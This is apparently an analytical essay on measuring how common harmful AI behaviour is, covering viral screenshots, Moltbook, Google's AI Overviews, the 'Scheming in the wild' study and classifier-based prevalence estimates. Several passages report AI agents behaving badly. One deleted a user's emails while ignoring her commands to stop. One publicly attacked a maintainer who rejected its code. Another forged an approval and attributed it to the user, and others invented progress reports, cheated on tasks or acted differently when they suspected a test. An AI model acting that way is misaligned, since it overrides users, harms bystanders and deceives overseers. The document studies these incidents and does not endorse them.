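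(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

If a tester enters the prompt 300 times and never gets the harmful answer, the behavior could still occur up to about 1% of the time, at 95% confidence. That limit is 3 divided by the number of tries, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 100,000 users entered the same prompt under the same conditions, up to about 1,000 of them could get the harmful answer. A tester would miss a behavior that occurs once in 500 tries more than half the time after 300 tries.

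Most public tests are far smaller than that. With ten clean tries, the upper bound is 26%. In the dispute over the Indian street, the commenter and Gupta's news outlet each published one picture made from the short prompt. Neither picture contained potholes or political hoardings, but the outlet's did contain haze, one of the things the poster had supposedly asked for. Two clean tries are compatible with a rate as high as 78%, so they barely support the accusation that he had hidden part of his request.

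The bound also applies only to the conditions that the testers used. Three hundred clean answers from a repaired model are little evidence about the faulty one. Futurism's *Google Accuses Users of Exaggerating Problems With Its Disastrous AI Search Tool* quotes Google's 2024 advice to check suspicious AI Overviews images by repeating the search. That check has the same weakness, because Google also removed some of the results that had gone viral. A company that has kept the old model and its system prompt can run a fairer test than any outsider can, and repeat it thousands of times.

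Asking a chatbot whether it would say something doesn't test whether a screenshot of it is genuine. In 2026, screenshots on X appeared to show Gemini losing patience with a user who kept asking why KFC is called KFC, then making a threatening remark about finding him after he mentioned ChatGPT. The post passed 14.7 million views, and Google didn't comment. When Business Today asked Gemini whether it could make such a threat, Gemini repeatedly said it would not and called the screenshots a staged meme. It cited the creator's watermark and the scripted punchlines, but a watermark doesn't show whether the text beneath it is real. Business Today acknowledged that Gemini's answers couldn't prove the screenshots fake.

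Gemini's denial is uninformative because a chatbot normally can't look up other people's conversations, and one trained to describe itself as safe would probably deny making threats whether or not it had made any. A chatbot's explanations have the same flaw. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* reports that after the 2024 message to the student, forum members asked Gemini and ChatGPT what had gone wrong, and Gemini suggested a temporary glitch.

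An AI's confession is no more reliable than its denial. Geo.tv's *All hail to Cockroaches!* (2026) recounts how journalists pressed Google's AI for a link to a post about an Indian political movement. The AI eventually said the entire news story was fabricated, although the story was true and the AI had described it correctly earlier. A few messages later, it changed its position again.

### Who wrote the Moltbook posts?

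Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, screenshots showed agents apparently founding a religion, inventing a secret language and declaring hostility to humanity. Some of the screenshots were fabricated. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an investigation by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. He found that several of the most viral images were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

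Even a real Moltbook post may not have been written by an AI model. Li reports that the news outlet 404 Media found a security flaw that let people post as any agent. A database record matching a screenshot therefore proved only that the post had appeared under an agent's name.

Li tried to use the timing of posts to estimate how many agents had human help. The software behind most of the agents woke each one on a regular cycle, typically of four hours or more. A person who told an agent to post immediately would disrupt that cycle. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggested an agent running on its own, and a result above 1 suggested human intervention.

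| Timing of posts | Share of 9,838 authors |
|---|---|
| Regular (below 0.5) | 15.3% |
| In between | 29.9% |
| Irregular (above 1) | 54.8% |

These are shares of authors rather than posts, and fewer than a fifth of the 55,932 agents in the data posted often enough to classify. Li also looked for the earliest example of each of six viral themes, and none came from an agent that clearly posted at regular intervals. Talk of consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency promotion all began with agents that posted irregularly. Moltbook's own suggestions to agents included the phrase "my human," which struck many readers as eerie.

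Irregular timing is an imperfect sign of human involvement. A technical fault can make an agent post erratically, and a person can write a manifesto for an agent to post on schedule. Li found no link between timing and promotional or similar content, or between timing and the characteristics of the agents' owners. The method therefore depends mainly on what happened after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the accounts active in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall, which is consistent with people actively running them. But Li attributes a later surge of regular posters to their agents needing no manual reconfiguration and returning before the human operators. The two explanations conflict, so the percentages are best treated as a rough indication that human involvement was common.

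An agent that posts regularly may still be expressing opinions its owner gave it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files setting out what their agents believe, how they talk and when they post, and that some owners leave more latitude than others. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which draws on two months of Moltbook data, reports that its researchers could not determine whether a given agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. To authenticate a striking post, an investigator would need the owner's files and recent instructions, and a record of the underlying model's output.

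### Judging a claim that a post is fake

Companies have an interest in calling embarrassing posts fake, but sometimes they are right, and it can be hard to tell, as Chipotle's case shows. Its external communications manager, Sally Evans, told the trade publication CIO that the viral post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code," according to Fast Company. But CX Foundation treated the post as real and said on March 24 that Chipotle had already fixed the problem. In June, *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quoted developers who said that Pepper could write code and was still available. Gizmodo reported that developers had connected Pepper to a coding tool and that Chipotle then changed its product to stop them.

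These accounts can't all be right. If Pepper couldn't write code, Chipotle had no such fault to fix. If Chipotle had fixed it by March, the developers shouldn't have been able to use it in June. Gizmodo doesn't mention Evans's denial or describe a test of its own. Evans could also have been right that the image was fake but wrong that Pepper couldn't write code, since people can forge a picture of something an assistant really does.

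Accepting fakes and dismissing genuine posts both distort the estimate. Suppose an analyst finds 50 distinct posts about a harmful behavior, confirms 20, shows that 12 are fabricated and can't determine whether the other 18 are genuine. The number of genuine posts is then between 20 and 38, so counting all 50 would overstate it by at least 12. If the company announced that many of the posts were fake, that would be true, but it could lead the public to dismiss at least 20 genuine ones.

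A company that calls a post fake should identify the exact image and have a named person make the claim. It should say which dates, products and suppliers' records it searched, and whether the search could have found a conversation that the user had deleted. If it only failed to find a record, it should say so and not call the image a forgery. If it says the product can't behave as the image shows, it should let an outsider test the version that was running at the time. For a group of posts, it should say how many it confirmed, disproved and couldn't check.

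By that standard, Evans's denial was better than the anonymous one about McDonald's, because she gave her name and made a claim about Pepper that outsiders could test. As Fast Company reported them, neither statement came with evidence that readers could examine.

The poster should meet a similar standard by supplying the whole conversation, the time it took place and any saved instructions. He can also give the company written permission to publish its record of the conversation, which makes it much harder for the company to cite his privacy as a reason to withhold it.

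## Judging what a genuine viral post says about frequency

Even a screenshot that passes every check shows only one conversation. Ten million views would show how often people looked at the output, but the post would still document only one harmful conversation. To judge whether there were many others, the analyst has to consider how this one came to be so widely seen.

### From a single output to a viral post

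Three filters can come between everyday use and a viral post. Users try to elicit odd outputs, they post the most striking ones, and readers and ranking systems amplify a few of those posts.

Suppose a chatbot gives a disturbing answer once in every 5,000 tries of some provocative prompt. If 10,000 people each try the prompt once for fun, the chance that at least one of them gets the answer is about 86%. The public sees that answer but none of the thousands of ordinary replies, and a user who never types such a prompt may run no risk. A viral post rarely makes clear how many people were trying to provoke a harmful output, though many such outputs occur without anyone looking for them.

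People then choose what to publish, and even professional evaluators prefer the striking cases. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests. Its staff had found more than 100 solutions that they judged to be cheating, and after a quick review they kept the ones they thought most interesting. That is a sensible way to show what agents can do, but the average severity of those 18 cases is a poor guide to the severity of a typical case of cheating.

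Research on what spreads mostly concerns politics and news. In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analyzed 563,312 tweets on contested political topics and found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. This is only a correlation, and it is fragile. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) found that a model based on such words performed no better than a deliberately absurd one based on the letters X, Y and Z.

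The evidence on negativity is stronger because it comes from experiments. The news site Upworthy used to show readers different headlines for the same story at random. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed about 105,000 of these headlines, which were seen about 370 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%.

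Ranking systems also affect which posts people see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranking system chose for about 800 users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The ranked posts contained more anger and hostility toward political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts the system picked.

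None of these studies looked at chatbot screenshots, which may spread because they are funny or eerie, so the studies' percentages can't be used to correct a count. They suggest that how widely a post spreads depends on how it reads, which may have little to do with how often the behavior it describes happens.

Researchers who sample popular posts bring these filters into their data. For *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), Li, Ma and colleagues collected top-ranking Reddit posts about seven chatbots and their comments, then used a language model to sort the risks people described. Unreliable answers came up most often, and the mix of risks differed by chatbot, with Gemini linked more to privacy and Claude to security. These are shares of what people discuss under popular posts, so Gemini's link to privacy could reflect its behavior, its users' concerns or a few widely read stories.

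### Google's AI Overviews in May 2024

In May 2024, Google extended AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Within about two weeks, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One advised eating at least one rock a day, and another suggested glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

Google replied that practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots went viral. Few web pages took the question seriously, and the AI Overview drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google also described nonsensical new searches that seemed aimed at producing errors. It admitted that some odd or inaccurate results were real, but said that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots", including some about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. Google didn't say how many were fake, but The Decoder's *Google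 admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* changed its phrase to a claim that most of the shared screenshots were.

If Google was right about the searches, the rocks screenshot was almost no evidence that ordinary users had been getting that answer. It was better evidence of a wider fault, because a system that takes satire literally when it finds little else on a subject could fail on many other unusual questions. Even if only a few people asked each of these questions, the total number of people affected could be large. Google evidently thought the problem went beyond one query, since it made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on satire and on advice from user-generated content. To estimate the scale of such an incident, an analyst should count the searches that trigger the same fault, since perhaps nobody else asks the exact question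 in the screenshot.

Google reported finding a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries for which an AI Overview appeared. But a policy violation is much narrower than a wrong answer. Google said the term covers information that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, so an overview that gave the wrong opening hours for a pharmacy would presumably not count. It didn't say whether the advice about rocks counted. It said AI Overviews were in general about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows extracts from web pages, but gave no error rate for either.

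The published figure is also a rate per unique query, so it doesn't show how often people saw a violation. Suppose seven million different queries produce an average of ten overviews each, and only one query leads to a violation. If a viral screenshot prompts people to repeat that query 700,000 times, about 1% of all the overviews shown are violations. If only one person ever types it, once, the share is about one in 70 million. In both cases, the rate is one in 7 million unique queries.

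The number of violations Google found depends on how it looked for them, and it didn't say whether its staff had reviewed a random sample or mainly followed up complaints. The Decoder pointed out that neutral parties would have to investigate thoroughly to prove or disprove the company's claims. Outsiders could test their own queries, but only Google knew what people had searched for and what they had seen.

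In a later study by outside researchers, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. When an AI Overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same results page, their information was inconsistent in 33% of cases. Only 11% of the AI Overviews contained any medical safeguard. The study doesn't refute the earlier figure of one in 7 million, because an inconsistency doesn't show which answer was wrong and Google had changed the product since 2024. But the earlier figure concerned policy, and the 33% inconsistency rate shows that it offers little reassurance about reliability.

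### What *Scheming in the wild* counted

A systematic collection of posts might show a trend that a single viral post can't. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for real incidents in posts on X from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project. They define scheming as an AI covertly pursuing goals its developers or users didn't intend. However, they count "scheming-related" incidents, which need to meet only half of that definition, so an agent that openly deletes files against instructions can qualify.

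Their search found posts that mentioned AI, contained either a term related to scheming or an expression of shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The terms included "lie", "without permission", "skynet" and "yikes". A cheap language model then discarded clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.6 read the rest and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. The researchers counted posts that scored 5 or more as credible reports and merged reports of the same event.

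| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts kept after screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

The scoring step was also the main defense against fakes. Its prompt instructed the model to give zero to posts without a transcript, to penalize jokes, promotions, deliberate misuse and ordinary errors, and to choose the lower score when unsure. The researchers looked into the background of some cases, but in general the model saw only the post and its images, so a careful forgery could pass. Of the 698 incidents, 516 got a 5, the lowest qualifying score. A 5 means misconduct seems more likely than a mundane explanation, but the evidence may be incomplete, the behavior minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Only one incident got an 8, and none got a 9.

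Removing duplicates mattered because some events were reported far more often than others. Of the 895 reports, 112 described a single event in which an OpenClaw agent (OpenClaw is open-source software for running AI agents) deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring her commands to stop.

To find duplicates, the researchers first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the texts were at least slightly alike. Finally, they checked every group with three or more posts, and the paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this step. The check caught some mistakes, such as six reports of Claude deleting data that the software had merged but that described separate events.

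The paper also seems to have introduced a few errors. It counts five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, yet it describes one as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another as a follow-up to a different incident, and a third as a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion also appears to be the one Fortune covered in July 2025, nearly three months before the study period began. A few errors hardly change a total of 698, but the daily counts are based on posting dates, and a post may describe something that happened months earlier.

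Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38%, but this isn't a rate of misbehavior, because the denominator consists of posts that the search and screening had selected for signs of scheming. If the researchers had added more expressions of shock to the search, they would probably have collected more irrelevant posts, and the percentage would have fallen without any change in how AI systems behaved. Dividing by all 3.4 million posts has the same flaw. A true rate would require the number of conversations and agent sessions in those five months, including the uneventful ones that nobody posted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this denominator.

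### Whether the increase was real

The trend drew the most attention. The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed screening grew by a factor of 1.7, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction by a factor of 1.3. The researchers argue that if people had simply been talking more about AI, incidents would have grown at a similar pace to these posts.

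A statistical model fitted to the daily counts showed growth of about 47% a month. After adjustment for the volume of both kinds of post, the remaining trend was still statistically significant, at about 27% a month. Growth in online discussion may therefore account for a good part of the original figure, but not all of it.

The increase in the count is therefore very unlikely to be chance, and general chatter doesn't fully explain it. But the count also depends on how much people used AI agents and how readily they posted good evidence of a problem. A version of the reporting equation shows the difficulty:

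counted incidents = number of uses × incidents per use × chance that an incident becomes a credible post

The combinations below are invented, and each produces an increase of 4.9 times.

| Number of uses | Chance of a credible post | Incidents per use |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 times as many | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.4 times as many | 1.4 times as high | 2.5 times as many |
| 7 times as many | 1.4 times as high | half as many |

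In the last row, agents become twice as reliable while the count rises almost fivefold. Comparing incidents with posts about AI can't rule this out, because agent use may have grown much faster than conversation about AI.

The timing of the increase doesn't establish its cause. The count averaged 2.0 incidents a day in the first 32 days, about 3.6 a day over the next 88, and 10.0 a day in the last 32, so most of the growth came late. OpenClaw had appeared in November, and OpenAI and Anthropic released new models for coding agents in February. The late surge could have happened because many more people had started using agents or because the new models were more likely to break rules. Publicity could also have contributed. The researchers counted the email deletion only once, but reading about it may have prompted other users to post their own stories.

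Scoring errors are also possible. To test the scoring, two researchers chose 52 posts, some relevant and some irrelevant, and rated them. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the researchers agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a small error rate. If Claude wrongly accepted one in 1,000 unsuitable posts, it would let through about 180 false reports, a fifth of the 895.

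A constant error rate of that kind couldn't have caused the trend, because false reports would have grown only about as fast as the screened posts. But a change in the kind of mistake people posted could have caused it. The scoring prompt had Claude disregard hallucinations but treat deleting valuable data or disobeying explicit instructions as misalignment. A chatbot that misunderstands a request usually gives a wrong answer, while an agent may delete a folder. As people moved from chatbots to agents, ordinary misunderstandings could have shifted from a category the study excluded to one it counted.

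Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to guard against this by telling Claude to assume a mundane error when in doubt. They still say that telling scheming from malfunction is perhaps their most fundamental difficulty, and that poor understanding of instructions may better explain some of the worst deletions. An increase in such accidents would still matter, because users lose their files either way, but it wouldn't show that AI systems had become more deceitful.

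The researchers are inconsistent about what their trend means. They say in one passage that the data can indicate whether prevalence is rising or falling, but in another that the method can't reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme, because deployment and reporting habits change too. The second statement is safer to rely on. News coverage was less careful. Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says* quotes the Guardian's description of a "five-fold rise in misbehavior", which treats a count of posts as a count of what AI systems did.

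Later figures from the same project, now called the Loss of Control Observatory, cast doubt on any simple upward trend. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents this as a record. Yet the original study counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12. If the methods stayed the same, the number must have fallen by nearly half by June before recovering in July. Growth of 47% a month would have produced close to 2,000 incidents in July. The observatory may have changed its search or scoring since the original study, which would make the comparison with March unreliable. In that case, the rise from June to July would also need to be checked for changes in method.

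### Harms that seldom go viral

Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, because some incidents are confidential and others go unnoticed, which keeps them out of public posts as well as tickets. According to Eastern Eye, software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, so incidents in fields such as healthcare and education are probably underrepresented.

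Because only some users post and only some posts go viral, the rarer of two harms can look more common. Suppose a chatbot gives a ridiculous cooking tip 1,000 times. If one user in 100 posts it and one in ten of those posts goes viral, the expected number of viral posts is one. Over the same period, the chatbot gives 100,000 people slightly wrong advice about managing debt. If one in 50,000 posts about it and one in 100 of those posts goes viral, the expected number is 0.02, although the bad advice is 100 times as common as the cooking tip. Users may be even less likely to post about harms that are shameful or develop slowly, such as growing dependence on a companion character.

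The absence of viral posts is stronger evidence against a widespread harm if that harm was likely to attract attention. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a harm is widespread, and assumes that nothing would go viral if it weren't. If a widespread harm would have had a 90% chance of going viral, silence lowers the analyst's estimate to about 9%. If it would have had only a 2% chance, silence lowers the estimate to 49.5%. A week without screenshots is therefore good evidence that a popular chatbot isn't swearing at all its users, but almost no evidence about whether it is encouraging delusions.

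Public incident databases share much of this bias because many of their entries come from news reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect news coverage to favor incidents that are novel or emotional, have a human story, or cause easily measured harm, such as a death. They expect technical incidents with modest consequences to get less coverage. They report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found on X.

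The gap also appears in more recent totals. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), that database added 148 incidents from May through July. The observatory counted more than twice as many in July alone, even though it looks for a much narrower range of behavior. The two totals follow different rules, and the database's editors may well have rejected many of the minor cases on X. Neither total shows how many incidents occurred.

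The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that builds its entries from news articles. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), its entry on the observatory's July figures, treats more than 300 reported incidents as a single event. This is reasonable for a database of news events, but a fatal accident and a summary of hundreds of cases can count equally in the total.

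Changing the denominator doesn't remove the bias. The OECD says incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if newspapers published more articles about AI companies' profits, even if AI systems behaved as before.

### What viral posts can establish

One well-documented case can prove that a behavior exists outside the laboratory. In the incident that scored 8 in *Scheming in the wild*, an AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh turned it down, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh gave his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which didn't appear designed to provoke an attack.

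Posts can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. Several posts showed models wrongly treating real conversations as tests and changing their answers as a result. In another, Claude reportedly wrote itself a message approving the launch of a website, acted on it, and then told the user that the approval had come from him. A company could turn each of these into a test and run it thousands of times, or search its logs for the same pattern. Either method would estimate frequency better than waiting for more screenshots.

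A sudden change in the number of posts is also worth investigating, once the analyst has ruled out the most ordinary explanations. The posts may all concern one event, as 112 did in the case of the deleted emails. A news story may have sent people back to old conversations, or a popular new product may have brought in many new users. The observatory's figures give AI companies a good reason to compare random samples of agent sessions from June and July, but they can't show that agents misbehaved twice as often in July as in June.

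## Estimating scale with reports as one input

A company that stores its conversations can estimate the scale of an incident by checking a random sample of them, rather than inferring it from complaints. Staff can still use reports to learn what to look for, and can later compare them with the sample to see which affected users didn't report the problem.

### From confirmed reports to a traffic sample

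Staff should first read the confirmed reports and define the harmful behavior in writing. If a chatbot has been approving dangerous combinations of medicines, some replies may say the combination is safe, while others mention the risk but call it negligible. A definition based on the best-known screenshot would probably cover only the first kind. Two people should then separately label the same few dozen conversations and revise the definition to settle any disagreements before anyone labels the sample. If staff widen the definition later, they will have to relabel the whole sample.

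Reports contain only the variants that somebody complained about. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find others. OpenAI used language models to search for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then to judge whether the chatbot had caused it. The search found a chatbot that promised to work in the background and invented progress reports, and a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows after an ambiguous request. Conversations with worsening moods were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. They are a good place to look for variants, but they can't be used to measure prevalence, and the search will tend to miss users who liked the harmful reply.

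Every conversation from the incident should have the same chance of entering the traffic sample, whether or not anyone complained, but companies often leave some traffic out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) sampled ChatGPT traffic uniformly but excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. The paper says its rates best represent the traffic that remained. If exclusions remove 3 million of 10 million conversations, a prevalence of 0.2% in the sample means 14,000 harmful conversations among the other 7 million, and the number among the excluded ones is unknown. Confirmed reports from the excluded traffic would at least show that the behavior occurred there too.

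In the running example, suppose the company can sample from all 10 million conversations. Staff check 50,000 at random and confirm that 100 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.2%. The standard error of a count of 100 is about 10, so the 95% interval runs from about 80 to 120 cases, or 0.16% to 0.24%. That implies 16,000 to 24,000 harmful conversations in total.

The precision depends mostly on how many cases the staff find. In 5,000 conversations they would find about ten, and the interval would run from about 10,000 to 37,000. If they found none in 50,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound for all traffic would still be about 600 cases.

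These intervals are too narrow if a few users account for many of the cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of 82 scientific papers, handled a similar problem by repeatedly redrawing whole papers at random, rather than single pairs of review comments, to calculate its intervals. A chatbot company can redraw whole users in the same way. To estimate how many users the behavior reached, it should sample users and check all their conversations from the period, because a sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users.

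### Learning the reporting rate for this incident

With an estimate of scale, the company can work out how often harmful conversations led to reports. If it estimates 16,000 to 24,000 harmful conversations and staff confirm 400 thumbs-downs about the behavior, the reporting rate is about 1.7% to 2.5%. To find those 400, staff would have to check all 50,300 thumbs-downs. They could instead check a random 5,000, confirm about 40 and multiply by ten, but the interval would be wider.

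The 100 harmful conversations in the sample are too few to estimate the reporting rate precisely by counting how many got a thumbs-down. The expected count is two, and two out of 100 is compatible with any reporting rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

Comparing the sample with the reports can also show which users rarely report the behavior. Suppose 30 of the 100 sampled cases are in languages other than English, but only 20 of the 400 confirmed thumbs-downs are. Then about 6,000 harmful conversations in other languages produced 20 reports, a rate of 0.3%, while about 14,000 in English produced 380, a rate of 2.7%. A company that relied only on the reports would think the problem was almost entirely in English.

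The company can also use the reporting rate to estimate the number of harmful conversations between samples. If it gets 200 confirmed thumbs-downs the following week and the reporting rate hasn't changed, that week had about 8,000 to 12,000 harmful conversations. If a news story has doubled the reporting rate, the true number is half that. The company should therefore draw a small new sample after any major publicity or change to the feedback form.

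### When a classifier does the labeling

Reading 50,000 conversations is slow, so a company will usually have a language model flag the likely cases. The share it flags is not the prevalence, because the model misses some harmful conversations and flags some harmless ones. Correcting for this requires its sensitivity and its specificity, the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The Rogan-Gladen estimator then works as it does for reports, with q as the share flagged, sensitivity in place of r1, and 1 − specificity in place of r0:

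p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the classifier flags 600 of the 50,000 conversations, or 1.2%, and has a sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | Estimated prevalence | Harmful conversations in 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 0.63% | 63,000 |
| 99% | 0.25% | 25,000 |
| 98.85% | 0.06% | 6,300 |
| 98.7% | below zero | impossible |

Without correction, the estimate would be 120,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncorrected shares are too high when the true share is low and too low when it is high. With 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the dividing line is a true share of about 4.8%, so the uncorrected share will be too high for almost any rare harm.

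To learn the specificity, staff have to label harmless conversations by hand and see how many the classifier flags. If it flags 50 of 5,000, the best estimate is 99%, but the 95% interval runs from about 98.7% to 99.3%, the full range of the table. Lee and colleagues combine this uncertainty with the other two sources of error. With n conversations in the traffic sample, m0 hand-labeled harmless ones and m1 hand-labeled harmful ones, the variance of the estimated prevalence is approximately

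[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m0 + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m1] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

With 5,000 harmless and 100 harmful conversations labeled by hand, the interval for prevalence runs from zero to about 0.6%. Almost 90% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate and less than 1% from the sensitivity estimate, so extra labeling should go to harmless conversations. In an example from Lee and colleagues with a much less accurate classifier (70% specificity and 90% sensitivity), about 200 hand-labeled cases were enough to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points. An interval that wide would be useless for a harm with 0.2% prevalence.

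When the correction gives a negative result, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets the estimate to zero. This is reasonable arithmetic, but a company shouldn't then announce that it found no harm, because the result means only that false alarms could account for everything the classifier flagged.

An easier solution is for staff to read the 600 flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, so that the classifier's specificity no longer affects the estimate. If 80 of the 600 are harmful and the classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations, the sample contains about 100, a prevalence of 0.2%. If the classifier catches only 40%, the sample contains about 200, a prevalence of 0.4%, and the estimated total is 40,000 harmful conversations.

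Confirmed reports are known to be harmful, so they can be used to test the classifier's sensitivity. The result may be too high, though, because people probably report the more blatant cases, which a classifier also finds more easily. Staff should also read conversations that the classifier did not flag. In this example, only about 20 of those 49,400 conversations are harmful, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain about two. It is more efficient to read a larger share of the conversations that nearly met the threshold for a flag, and to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

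Sensitivity can be very low in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model checking the work of AI agents handling transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. If such a model flags 10% of cases, the true share could be between 29% and 56%. This is a rough illustration because the study measured sensitivity for patterns of defects and applied it to individual turns. In one part of the study the model flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the prevalence from that.

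If a classifier catches all 30 harmful conversations in a test, its true sensitivity could still be as low as about 90%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore does not treat a measured sensitivity of 100% as certain. After it corrected for classifier errors, the interval for the difference in one comparison still included zero. In another comparison, changing seven of 600 labels would have erased the difference.

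Companies often want to know whether an update made a behavior more common, but using the same correction for both versions is risky. Suppose the classifier's specificity is 99% on the old model's replies but 98.85% on the new model's, perhaps because the new one writes more warmly. An analyst who assumes 99% for both would find an increase of about 0.19 percentage points, or 19,000 conversations, even if the behavior was equally common in both versions.

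*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large such differences can be. It measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. When the model Gemma 4 31B marked answers to biology questions, it scored 0.53 on answers from one model and 0.18 on answers from another. In one test on real data, applying one model's correction to both gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The judge was marking exam answers right or wrong, but a classifier for manipulation or flattery depends on tone at least as much as such a judge does, so the company should measure the classifier's errors separately for each model version.

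### Estimates from overlapping lists

If a company can't draw a random sample, it may try to estimate the unreported cases from the overlap between two sets of reports. Ecologists do something similar when they mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose staff have 400 confirmed thumbs-downs and 300 confirmed tickets, and 30 conversations appear on both lists. A tenth of the tickets concern conversations that also got a thumbs-down. If thumbs-downs capture a tenth of all harmful conversations, there must be 4,000:

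estimated cases = 400 × 300 / 30 = 4,000

The true number is 20,000. The formula assumes that users who click thumbs-down are no more likely than anyone else to file a ticket. If that were true, only about six conversations would appear on both lists. About 30 do, because the same people tend to use both channels.

These numbers could arise if 4,000 of the harmful conversations involved users who sometimes complain and 16,000 involved users who never do. Of the 4,000, 10% would get a thumbs-down and 7.5% would lead to a ticket, independently of each other. The formula would then correctly estimate the 4,000 but miss the other 16,000. Adding a third list, such as emails to executives, can show whether some lists overlap more than expected, but it won't find people who never appear on any list.

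The estimate can also be too high. If users who have clicked thumbs-down feel they have done enough and don't write a ticket, there might be only three shared cases, and the estimate would be 40,000. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If staff recognize only 15 of the 30 shared cases because some tickets are anonymous, the estimate doubles to 8,000.

The method works properly if one of the lists is a random sample, because whether a conversation is sampled doesn't depend on whether the user complained. The traffic sample contains 100 cases, and about two of them should be among the 400 with a thumbs-down, which gives an estimate of 100 × 400 / 2 = 20,000. But if the overlap happened to be one or three, the estimate would be 40,000 or about 13,000. The company knows that it sampled one conversation in 200, so it can get a much better estimate by multiplying the 100 cases by 200.

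### Repeated reports of one problem

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) gives a way to estimate reporting rates from reports alone. Cities rely on residents to tell them about fallen trees and broken pavements. A neighborhood that sends few reports may have few problems or few people who report them, and the paper proves that the number of reported problems isn't enough to tell which. The method uses repeat reports. Once one person has reported a fallen branch, the city knows it exists and can see how quickly other people report it.

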